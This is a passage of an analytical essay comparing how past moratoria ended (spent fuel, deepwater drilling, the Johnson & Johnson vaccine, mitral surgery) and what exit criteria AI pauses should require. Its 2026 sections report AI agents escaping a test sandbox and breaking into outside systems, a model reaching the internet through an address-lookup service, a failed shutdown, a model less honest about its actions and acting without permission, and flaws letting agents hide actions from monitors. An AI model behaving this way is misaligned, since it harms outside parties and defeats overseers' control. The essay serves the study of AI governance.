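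That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing final licences that depended on the rejected rule until it had dealt with the court's ruling. It ended the suspension two years later, in *In the Matter of Calvert Cliffs 3 Nuclear Project, LLC*, because it had approved a new rule and an environmental impact statement covering all three points. The law behind the case requires agencies to examine environmental effects but does not forbid harmful projects, so the judges had asked only for an analysis.

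The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did learn something, since its staff analysed leaks and fires in more detail and considered indefinite storage, but they worked with existing information. Research on how storage casks age over periods of up to 300 years was due to finish around the end of the decade, and the NRC explained that the law did not require it to wait. This position is reasonable, because an agency could always find another study to wait for, but it means that the pause ended before the most relevant research was complete. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had joined the lawsuit, objected in *Nuclear Waste Storage Decision Poses Long-Term Public Health Risks* (2014) that utilities could now store the fuel at reactors indefinitely while nobody could challenge a licence over the waste.

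The American Nuclear Society's *Surface storage of used nuclear fuel* reports that NRC chairman Allison Macfarlane worried the finding would help the country avoid building a repository. The original question was when there would be somewhere to put the waste, but the NRC resumed licensing by showing that its analysis no longer depended on the answer. The United States still has no repository for this fuel.

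The pause also caused little disruption. It affected 24 licensing actions, but staff kept working on the applications, and World Nuclear News' *NRC approves final rule on used fuel storage* lists just two that needed only a final decision when the pause ended. So the NRC was under little pressure to finish early and could use a slow procedure with public meetings across the country.

### Deepwater drilling

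On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 workers and left BP's Macondo well pouring oil into the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, suspended deepwater drilling in May. After a court blocked that order, he issued another on 12 July in the Department of the Interior's *Decision memorandum regarding the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* (2010). The new suspension was to last until 30 November unless he decided earlier that the threats had been dealt with.

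Salazar gave three reasons and thought each was sufficient on its own. Investigators did not yet know why the accident had happened or which safety measures would prevent another. Oil companies had no proven way to contain a deepwater blowout. The ships and crews needed to clean up a second spill were busy with the first. BP had claimed in March that it could skim 491,721 barrels of oil a day, but by early July it was averaging fewer than 900.

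These topics were unusually clear, but Salazar set no measurable standard for any of them. He considered letting lower-risk drilling resume early if it met defined criteria, but rejected the idea because too many questions were unanswered to define those criteria. He also wrote that he did not intend to wait for every investigation to finish.

Salazar lifted the suspension on 12 October, seven weeks early. The Department of the Interior's *Termination of the suspension of certain offshore permitting and drilling activities* gives reasons that differ considerably in strength. Spill response had clearly improved, because BP had sealed the well and freed the equipment. Two new drilling safety rules, issued on 30 September, covered well design and the testing of blowout preventers, the stacks of valves and blades meant to seal a well in an emergency. Salazar said these rules addressed the "suspected"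 causes of the accident. On containment, he relied largely on commitments. BP had agreed to share its equipment, the major oil companies had promised $1 billion for a new containment system, and officials were still working out how to enforce such promises.

Salazar also told the offshore regulator to approve no deepwater well that the suspension had covered until the operator had written, enforceable commitments to provide containment equipment promptly. This differed from Three Mile Island, where the pause ended while important equipment was still on order. No company met Salazar's requirement until mid-February 2011, according to BSEE, the agency that now regulates offshore safety. On 28 February its predecessor, BOEMRE (2011), announced the first permit, for a well owned by Noble Energy. Noble had a contract to use a capping stack, which can be lowered onto a leaking well to stop the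 flow.

The actual resumption therefore came four and a half months after the moratorium officially ended. New rules and promises were enough to end the moratorium, but resumption required a protective measure that officials had checked against the particular well. Outside pressure may also have affected the timing. Banerjee (2011) reported that the courts and Congress were increasingly pressing the department to approve wells faster.

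The best evidence about the accident came after both dates. Salvage crews raised the failed blowout preventer from the seabed in September 2010, but testing began only on 15 November and finished on 4 March 2011, four days after the first permit. Det Norske Veritas' *Forensic Examination of Deepwater Horizon Blowout Preventer* (2011) concluded that the force of the escaping oil and gas had bent the drill pipe against the side of the well, just above the blades that should have cut it. The hydraulic circuits still worked when the engineers tested them, so a device could have passed that kind of test and still failed in a blowout. The rules of September 2010 could not have been written to correct this weakness, because they predated the finding.

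This does not make the first permit reckless, because a capping stack can stop the oil even if no one knows why the blowout preventer failed. But the stack arrives after the explosion, so it does not protect the workers on the rig.

### The Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On 13 April 2021 the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended pausing the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Doctors had reported six cases of a rare and severe blood clot among 6.8 million recipients, all within about two weeks of vaccination, according to POZ (2021). The agencies wanted time to review the cases and to warn doctors that a standard treatment for clots could make this kind worse.

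The CDC's advisory committee met the next day but did not vote, since several members thought they had too little information. When it met again on 23 April, there were 15 confirmed cases in about 8 million doses, and three of the patients had died. All 15 were women, and 13 were under 50. The committee voted ten to four, with one abstention, to recommend the vaccine for adults again, and the agencies lifted the pause that evening.

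The new evidence doubled the known rate of clots in ten days, from about 0.9 to 1.9 per million doses, but it also showed the committee who was at risk and let it compare the harm with the benefit. For every million doses given to women aged 18 to 49, CDC scientists expected seven cases of clotting and estimated that the vaccine would prevent 297 hospital admissions and six deaths from COVID-19. For every million given to women of 50 and over, they expected one case and estimated that the vaccine would prevent 2,454 admissions and 394 deaths. If a fifth of clotting cases were fatal, as among the first 15, the seven cases among younger women would mean one or two deaths, compared with the six prevented.

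Officials deciding on gain-of-function research in 2017 had no common unit of this kind. The vaccine comparison was still open to the objection that other vaccines did not cause these clots. Even for younger women, Johnson & Johnson's vaccine was clearly better than no vaccine, but it was not worth choosing over a different one they could get the same week. The estimate therefore depended on which comparison the committee chose.

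The two meetings come close to an experiment, because the same committee, with the same powers, declined to recommend resumption on 14 April and recommended it on 23 April, and mainly the information had changed. Procedure and protective measures also played a part, since the FDA cites the committee's meetings in explaining its decision, and the vaccine returned with a warning about clots. But procedure alone does not easily explain why the pause continued after the first meeting, when the review body already existed.

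Later decisions also fit the learning explanation, because regulators who had loosened the rules on earlier data tightened them as more cases appeared. In December 2021, the committee recommended that people choose other vaccines where possible. In May 2022, with 60 confirmed cases and nine deaths, the FDA restricted the vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another.

### Mitral valve surgery

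The other medical pause was much longer. Rheumatic fever can scar the heart's mitral valve until too little blood gets through. In 1923 Elliott Cutler, a surgeon in Boston, cut into a girl's narrowed valve, and she lived for several years. Most of those who had similar operations soon died. By the end of the 1920s surgeons had given up, and they did not try again until 1945. *The Clinical Moratorium* (1970), Judith Swazey and Renée Fox's study of the episode, uses that term for a period in which doctors stop using an experimental treatment on patients. This pause stretches the definition of a moratorium, because the surgeons never declared a halt or set an exit condition.

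By 1945 surgeons had protections that Cutler had lacked, including penicillin, better anaesthesia and ready supplies of blood. They also had better evidence that a heart could survive more handling than many doctors believed, because Dwight Harken, an American army surgeon, had removed bullets and shell fragments from in and around the hearts of more than a hundred soldiers without a death. Surgeons also came to understand one of Cutler's mistakes. He had cut away part of the valve in some patients, which replaced a narrow valve with a leaking one. It was safer to split the scarred flaps where they had grown together.

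This moratorium seems to have ended on evidence, but the direct evidence came only after operations had resumed. Charles Bailey, in Philadelphia, resumed on the basis of a theory, some indirect evidence and better protection. He lost his first patient in 1945 and three more by the morning of 10 June 1948. He had booked another operation at a different hospital for that afternoon, so that a death in the morning could not stop him, and that patient lived. Harken succeeded six days later, and results like these led other surgeons to adopt the operation.

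### How the five compare

| Pause | Announced exit condition | Hazard evidence by resumption | New protection or review | Original question answered | What the exit rested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetal research, 1974–75 | A commission's recommendations | None that could settle a moral objection | Limits on risk; ethical review | Never | Procedure |
| Spent fuel, 2012–14 | Action on a court's ruling | New analysis of existing information | A new rule and impact statement | Not yet: no repository exists | Procedure |
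| Deepwater drilling, 2010 | An end date, or progress on three topics | Suspected causes of the accident | New rules; containment promised, then checked for each well | Partly, in March 2011 | Procedure, then protection |
| Johnson & Johnson vaccine, 2021 | A review of the reported cases | 15 cases in about 8 million doses, and an estimate of benefits | A warning; advice on treatment | Largely at resumption; more fully by 2022 | Evidence |
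| Mitral valve surgery, late 1920s to 1945 | None | Indirect, from other heart surgery | Penicillin, blood, better anaesthesia and technique | From 1948 | Protection and indirect evidence, then results |

The fetal-research and spent-fuel pauses largely fit the pattern of the three main cases, but the vaccine pause did not. How to classify the drilling and heart-surgery pauses depends on which date one uses, as it does for recombinant DNA.

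### What made evidence decisive

The vaccine pause ended on evidence partly because people could count the harm. Reactor meltdowns and blowouts are also easy to count, but they are so rare that a pause of a few months is unlikely to produce another, whatever the true risk. The vaccine differed in the number of people already exposed. If only 10,000 people had received it, and the risk of a clot was one in a million, there would have been about a 1 per cent chance of seeing even one case, and the pause could not have ended on evidence in ten days.

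Information also has to keep arriving after the activity stops. People vaccinated in early April were still falling ill during the pause, and doctors who had heard the warning recognised and reported earlier cases. This avoided the circularity problem that troubled the scientists at Asilomar. Drilling was an intermediate case. Stopping it ended experience from new wells, but investigators could still examine the wrecked rig and the failed blowout preventer. For mitral surgery, useful information came only when a war provided evidence from soldiers with different injuries.

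When harm follows exposure quickly, people can gather evidence before they lose patience. The clots appeared within about two weeks, and Cutler's patients mostly died within days. A cancer caused by a recombinant virus might take decades to appear, and a storage cask could take longer than a human lifetime to leak. But quick harm doesn't guarantee that the evidence will come in time. An oil well blows out in minutes, and the drilling moratorium still ended before the forensic tests began.

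Of the four features, separation between the decision-maker and the developer is the weakest predictor of whether a pause ends on evidence. The vaccine pause had this separation, since Johnson & Johnson did not decide when it ended. But the NRC does not build reactors and the Interior Department does not own oil wells, and their pauses ended on procedure or protection. In heart surgery, the developer decided for himself, and evidence still eventually settled the matter. Separation seems to matter more for how decision-makers respond to bad evidence. The FDA could restrict a vaccine it had not made, whereas Bailey arranged his operations so that another death would not stop him.

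Eight pauses are too few to test four features, especially when the features tend to occur together and only the vaccine pause clearly ended on evidence. That pause also differed from the others in ways that could explain the result just as well. A national system for reporting side effects already existed, doctors had long counted deaths, and every week of delay left people exposed to COVID-19, which gave officials a strong reason to get an answer quickly. There is also no complete list of moratoria from which to draw a fair sample.

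The first three features need less support from cases than the fourth because they mostly describe what must be true for evidence to exist by a given date. The claim that officials will act on that evidence is separate and rests here mainly on the two vaccines. RotaShield had the same advantages as Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Doctors could count the harm, many babies had already been vaccinated, and the illness appeared soon afterward. RotaShield's pause ended in withdrawal, so these conditions make evidence more likely to decide the outcome, but they don't make the activity more likely to resume.

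## The conditions set for ending AI pauses

People who propose a pause in AI development usually explain in detail what should stop, but say much less about when it may resume. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, attributes this to the first people who wrote about limits on the most capable ("frontier") systems, who concentrated on the restrictions. The companies that paused in 2026 soon had to give some reason for resuming, since most of their pauses lasted weeks.

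The categories used for bacteria and reactors also work for AI if one separates a model's behaviour from the barriers around it. Suppose a model is good at breaking into computers. If testers remove the barriers and record how often it attacks systems unrelated to its task, they get hazard evidence. If engineers retrain the model to attack less often, which is comparable to weakening a bacterium, or run it in a sandbox (a computing environment cut off from other systems), they are taking a protective measure. A failed attempt to escape the sandbox is evidence only about the barrier.

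### What the proposals require

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Later that year Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated Pausing*, proposed that developers stop whenever tests reveal a dangerous capability. PauseAI, a protest movement founded in 2023, wants to halt training of the most powerful general systems. In October 2025 the institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at nearly all mental tasks. The same year Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, that would cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model.

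| Proposal | Condition for ending the pause | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | At least six months have passed, and developers and outside experts have adopted shared safety protocols | Fixed minimum time, plus procedure |
| Alaga and Schuett, 2023 | Precautions are in place and developers have reached certain safety thresholds | Protective measure |
| PauseAI | Developers know how to build the systems safely, and the systems stay under democratic control | Hazard evidence or protective measure, plus procedure |
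| Statement on superintelligence, 2025 | Broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support | Hazard evidence or protective measure, plus public consent |
| Scher and colleagues, 2025 | An established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work | Evidence about a protective measure |

The open letter called for a pause of *at least* six months, so reaching the six-month mark would not have been enough to end it. Developers were to use the time to agree on protocols, audited by independent experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also said that powerful systems should be developed only once people are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. Suppose every developer had stopped in March 2023, and by September they had an audited set of protocols that nobody had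 yet tried on a more powerful model. A developer could have resumed on the grounds that six months had passed and the protocols were in place, while a critic could have objected that the required confidence was still missing. Berg's letter of 1974 left room for the same kind of disagreement. No leading developer stopped in 2023, so the question never had to be settled.

Alaga and Schuett tied both the start and the end of a pause to tests. Under their scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops certain work, and other developers stop related work once they hear of it. They then study the capability, add precautions and resume when they reach the thresholds. Such a pause would be narrow, and research on the danger could continue because the developer would still have the model that failed. The biologists of 1974 had nothing comparable to study, since they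 had stopped before making the molecules they feared. But the scheme depends heavily on who sets the thresholds, because a developer that sets its own can choose one it already meets.

PauseAI asks for more, and if its condition is a demand for proof, it resembles the guarantee of zero risk that the mayor of Cambridge wanted in 1976 and that no biologist could give. Some researchers do hope for proofs in the strict sense. Finke describes a plan by Tegmark and Omohundro to extract the algorithms a neural network has learned and verify that they meet a stated safety requirement. Even a valid proof would cover only the requirement that somebody had thought to write down. PauseAI can answer that people who want to build a dangerous technology should have to show it is safe, and Morone and Woodhouse also place the burden of proof on them. That is a good reason to refuse permission when the evidence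 is poor, but it doesn't settle how good the evidence has to be.

The 2025 statement sets a safety condition and a social one, as the organisers of the 2015 summit on genome editing did, and requires both to be met. Public support does not fit any of the categories well. It is not evidence about the hazard and protects nobody directly, though a government would need some procedure, such as a vote, to establish that it exists. Pollsters could measure it if somebody first chose the question and the size of the majority required. Scientific consensus is harder to establish. The existence of a few prominent dissenters might be enough for someone to deny that there is one, and a consensus can also go further than the evidence, as happened when scientists dropped the word "epidemic" from what they had agreed about *E. coli* K-12.

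Scher and colleagues ask scientists to agree on something narrower, an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods", as quoted by Finke. ASI is artificial superintelligence, and alignment means making a system behave as people intend. Specialists could agree that a method works without agreeing on whether superintelligence would be good for the world. But nobody can try the method on a superintelligence while the treaty prevents anyone from building one, the same circularity that troubled the scientists at Asilomar. Finke expects that governments would raise a cap on computing power in steps. Each step would provide some evidence about the next, but the evidence would always come from a weaker system than the one in question.

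A few people want a pause to be permanent. Finke cites Aguirre, who argued in 2023 that nobody should ever develop AI beyond certain levels of capability. A permanent ban avoids the difficulties of measuring safety, but it also forgoes the benefits of more capable AI, even if the danger turns out to be small.

### The pauses of 2026

AI developers paused some of their work in 2026, on terms they set themselves. In July, AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks) escaped a hacking test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI stopped several kinds of work over the following weeks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, paused its riskiest tests after a separate incident. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also held back some work. Much of the halted work was reinforcement learning,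 in which a model attempts tasks and an automatic grader rewards it for doing well.

| Pause | Announced condition | Reason given for resuming | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Announced only afterwards | Hardened research environments, wider monitoring | Protective measure |
| OpenAI: largest training run, until 28 August | Safeguards validated and more evidence of alignment | New safety and security requirements in place | Announced as evidence and protection, ended on protection |
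| OpenAI: most capable models, 20 September to 1 October | Confidence in additional safeguards | Attack tests, repairs, no internet access | Protective measure |
| AISI: highest-risk hacking tests, until about 1 October | Three named changes | The changes made | Protective measure |
| Anthropic: pretraining of new frontier models | A delay of six weeks | None needed | Fixed time |

On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause that had already ended. Outsiders cannot hold a company to conditions it publishes only after a pause is over. The protections were still substantial. OpenAI now required stronger sandboxes for any program that a model had written, and it separated risky work from the internet. It also monitored every training run in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous flagship,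 used tools. Detectors inside the model passed suspicious activity to more powerful automated investigators. If these found a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff were expected to stop the run unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covered.

A separate restriction concerned Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing for release. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra and was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, many of these workloads were still waiting to move to more secure systems. Meeting these requirements was the clearest condition OpenAI set that summer for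 ending a pause, since engineers could check each workload against a list. Outsiders saw only a summary of the requirements, so they could not verify whether a workload met them.

OpenAI's condition for resuming its largest run changed between the announcement of the pause and its end. On 18 August, OpenAI planned to hold the run while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to study the models' behaviour, validate its safeguards and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This condition partly required hazard evidence. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the run had restarted on 28 August, "after the new safety and security requirements were put in place". OpenAI may well have gathered the evidence in those ten days, but it did not give that evidence as the reason for restarting, and it named no outside body that had checked whether the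 requirements were met.

OpenAI did publish some hazard evidence in the same post, as part of its case for releasing Astra. It had added decoy targets to the hardest tasks from the test in which the July agents broke out, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Astra also never tried to bypass an automatic reviewer that had refused it permission for an action. These results bear directly on the hazard. Neither Asilomar's organisers nor the NIH could offer such evidence when they let work resume.

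Astra's clean record, like that of early recombinant DNA research, is weak evidence against a small risk unless there were very many tests. A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, and OpenAI later advised developers to track this possibility. The tests were also of Astra itself, while the restarted run was meant to produce future versions.

A later AI model can behave worse than its predecessor. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to go ahead without permission. The blogger thezvi quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s report of this in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Reassuring evidence about one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, just as the findings on K-12 were weak evidence about soil bacteria.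 K-12 stayed much the same from year to year, but further training changes a model, so developers would have to repeat the tests as training proceeds.

### The September pause and its end

On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, a research model in training at OpenAI got limited access to the internet. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the model had to identify the writer of a blog post, and its search tool returned nothing useful. It found that a service for looking up internet addresses forwarded queries to the outside, and used that service to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this in less than 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed, and staff cancelled the run by hand about two and a half hours later.

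The incident did little harm, but it tested the kind of protection OpenAI had relied on in August, and although detection worked, shutdown failed. The network controls announced that month were meant to ensure that compromising a single workload or service would not be enough to reach the internet. OpenAI had only begun to put them in place then, so this run may not have had all of them. Either way, the company had resumed training before it could be sure that its protections would work.

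OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). The condition doesn't specify the safeguards, and the only test of whether it has been met is OpenAI's own confidence. The second pause still counts in the company's favour, because OpenAI stopped at considerable cost over a breach that had hurt nobody, whereas the NIH committee of 1979 relaxed the recombinant DNA rules despite unwelcome results.

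OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, but did not make this public until 23 October, so outsiders had no chance to object for three weeks. In the meantime it had set teams of agents to break out of copies of its own research systems. According to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found unknown software flaws and configuration mistakes that let them leave sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed these problems and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

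This is all evidence about barriers, and it is better than what most earlier moratoria produced. TVA was still testing its hydrogen igniters when the NRC licensed the Sequoyah plant for full power. OpenAI attacked its barriers before it resumed, using something close to what it wanted to contain. It reported that it "did not find a route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are difficult to exploit, or easy ones that the monitors would notice. For the easy ones, safety depends on somebody stopping the run in time, which did not happen on 20 September. Each repair makes the system safer, but a long list of repairs suggests that there are more flaws to find.

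Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the most important change, which was simpler: OpenAI now trains frontier models without access to the live internet, using stored copies of web pages. This protects outsiders even if a model misbehaves, much as a weakened bacterium protects them if a worker is careless. The separation is incomplete because OpenAI needs some outside connections to run and monitor the experiments. The separation also protects people only during training and testing. Customers want agents that use the live internet, so OpenAI will still have to find out what a model does there before releasing it.

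OpenAI has resumed training but intends to keep the restriction until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget notes that OpenAI did not explain what those safeguards would look like, so there is no stated standard for relaxing the restriction. OpenAI will not continue training the model that got out on 20 September.

Outsiders had looked at some of OpenAI's systems, but not at whether training was safe to resume. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI risks, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, and they replied that they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI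 training after security overhaul* (2026). As in the hearing on TMI-1, outsiders found important faults, but METR and Redwood had no power to make OpenAI wait for them.

### AISI and Anthropic

AISI set out its conditions more plainly. In August it reported that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people outside their task. It paused its highest-risk tests and named three changes it would make before resuming: tighter control of internet access, monitoring of tests while they run, and a review of how it designs them. On 1 October, AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) described how it had made each change and announced that it could resume most of the work. Anyone could compare the October list with the August one. However, AISI judged its own compliance, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's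 computer security specialists, and an organisation can complete a review of its test design without learning anything.

Unlike a pause in training, a pause in testing cuts off evidence of hazards just when people are asking for it, because tests are how researchers find out what a model can do. But in July the test itself was the dangerous activity. Researchers can't find out whether a model will attack other people's computers without giving it the chance, so they need better barriers than before. This is one reason protective measures came first in 2026.

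Some of OpenAI's smaller decisions gave more equal weight to protection and evidence. When staff noticed unwanted behaviour in an internal model built to work alone for long periods, OpenAI paused access to it, designed tests based on what they had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access. The pause was easy to end well because it concerned one model, few people were using it, and staff already knew which behaviour to test for.

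Anthropic also halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it wrote on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later decided to delay the pretraining of new frontier models (the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text) by six weeks, but said this had nothing to do with any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. A fixed delay is easy to verify and gives safety researchers more time, but it ends on schedule whether or not they have learned anything.

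### Standing rules

A company can also commit in advance to pause under certain conditions. Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models by how dangerous they might be and required stronger safeguards at each level. If the safeguards for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would pause until they were. The condition for ending a pause was therefore a protective measure, and Anthropic set it before it had any particular model to release.

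In February 2026 Anthropic dropped this pledge. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The argument for the change is that a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But a competitor's progress doesn't affect whether a model is safe, so a pause could now end, or never start, while the danger stayed the same. That September, thezvi proposed that Anthropic, which he thought was ahead, hold back its largest models until about the end of the year unless OpenAI released an upgrade or someone else caught up. This would slow the race a little, but the pause would also end because of a date or a rival's release.

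By August, Anthropic was arguing that no pause on its most capable models would be required if the safeguards in its 186-page report were followed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Replacing a pause with safeguards is reasonable if the safeguards are ready before the model is, but it makes their quality matter even more, since there is no halt during which anyone could check them.

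OpenAI has a looser rule. It has promised to respond to any "unacceptable safety risk", if necessary by slowing or stopping work on systems it cannot sufficiently safeguard. This implies that a pause would end once safeguards are sufficient, but OpenAI decides when the risk is unacceptable and when it no longer is.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September during the pause, proposed a stricter condition, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings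 behaviour that nobody has seen before.

A requirement to write a document is procedural, but most of what OpenAI wanted in the document was protective. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main recommendations. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and build monitors that pause a run automatically. They should also measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a limit above which the run may not continue. This limit is the closest thing in the guidelines to a measurable criterion, because a developer could fail to meet it. The guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also described the company's safeguards for using models internally and releasing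 them.

OpenAI restarted its own training three days after proposing the rule. In the statement quoted by The Tribune, it justified the restart by citing its tests and repairs and did not mention a safety case. The company had presented safety cases as a goal, so this did not break a promise. But the restart was the first good opportunity to publish even a rough safety case, because the engineers had just collected most of the material and outsiders wanted to know why training was safe to resume.

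OpenAI had already promised concrete proposals for "pacing the frontier" in its policy paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. By the start of December, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, had gone further and suggested that all developers adopt common capability thresholds. Before a model crossed each one, its developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards. For the first threshold, they wanted the test to be whether the developer could still monitor what the model was doing, because OpenAI had found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The thresholds could move as confidence in safety techniques grew.

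Under this scheme a developer would know in advance where it had to stop and roughly what it had to show, which is more than any of the 2026 pauses offered. Its weak point is the measurement. OpenAI prefers to base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. Perplexity depends on which text a laboratory uses and how it divides that text into pieces, so if two laboratories agree to stop at the same value, one may reach it with a much stronger model than the other. According to InfoCom, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI published its own figures to start a common scale, but they come from internal code and nobody outside the company can verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce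 the thresholds and what part governments would play.

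## What an exit criterion for an AI pause should require

An exit criterion for an AI pause must specify what happens if the pause is due to end and nobody yet knows whether the next model would be dangerous. Some people would continue the pause until researchers find out. Others would let work resume under strict review, because researchers may never find out. A criterion can also combine the two by having a review body allow limited work, then expanding or stopping that work in response to particular findings.

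### Requiring evidence

A pause that ends on anything other than evidence can leave the danger unchanged. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarises a 2023 debate among people who all thought AI dangerous, and reports that the organisers found no participant to defend a simple six-month halt. Developers would end such a halt about where they began, or worse off. Chips would keep improving during the halt, so developers might then make in one jump progress that would otherwise have been gradual, with less chance to find faults in simpler systems first.

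The same objection applies to a pause that ends when a government sets up a review body, because the government can do that within months without anyone learning anything about the models.

Requiring evidence also gives developers a reason to pay for it. Between 2014 and 2017, nobody measured how often workers in high-containment laboratories become infected, perhaps partly because funding could resume without that figure. If an AI developer cannot restart its largest training run until it knows how often its models attack outside systems, it will probably fund the work to find out.

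AI testers can copy a model and run the same kind of test tens of thousands of times, which nobody could have done with a feared biology experiment in 1975. To be 95 per cent confident that a model attacks outside systems in fewer than one task in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 independent tests without an attack. A model that attacked in one task in 10,000 would have only about a 5 per cent chance of getting through them all (0.9999^30,000). But the result covers only tasks like the ones in the tests, and customers may give the model very different ones.

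An exit criterion that requires "no successful attacks" means little unless it also specifies who attacks the system and for how long. Finke describes the test in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), where people with good incentives spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers out of a protected model. They succeeded on many individual test cases, but nobody succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

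### Accepting procedure and making it strong

The main argument against requiring evidence is that the evidence may never be good enough, and governments and companies tend to abandon a condition that nobody can meet. If they abandon it suddenly, work may resume with no rules. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, goes further, arguing that the world may no longer be able to stop AI's advance but can still govern it, so leaders should concentrate on writing rules.

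Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also prefers rules to a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers build, test and restrain their models, and is not a fixed probability like the roll of a die. If he is right, good procedure helps to produce safety as well as certify it. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what would convince it of that.

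The feasibility of a long pause is disputed. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group argue that governments could sustain one for a decade or more by halting production of chips suited to training. Factories would still make chips that can run only approved models. Governments would have relatively few places to watch, because only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. If this approach worked, a demanding exit criterion could be enforced, although a new government could still abandon it.

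Amodei wants a much stronger procedure than the ones that ended earlier pauses. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes his proposals for American law. Developers would assess the risks before each training run, and again before using a model internally or selling it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and a regulator could ban the release of any that were too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees.

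In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi supports most of this but doubts that it would constrain developers enough. He points out that developers already test their models before release, and that a company can meet the law with a risk report that reveals little. He also says that evaluators have not received the full access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised, because the companies are protecting trade secrets.

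A legislature could at least partly solve these drafting problems, for example by specifying what access evaluators get and fining companies that refuse it. A harder problem is that an evaluator with complete access may still not know what to look for. Reviewers of gain-of-function research could see whole proposals and still had no good estimate of the risk.

### Opening work in steps

A drafter could combine the two approaches by letting a review body approve small experiments under strict conditions, then requiring specific findings before larger ones. The NRC did something similar when it allowed low-power tests at Sequoyah before full power. OpenAI also resumed its work in stages in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company prioritized moving safety and alignment work into secured environments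 and assessed individual workloads before allowing them to resume. This order makes sense because the safety work could help OpenAI decide whether to resume the rest.

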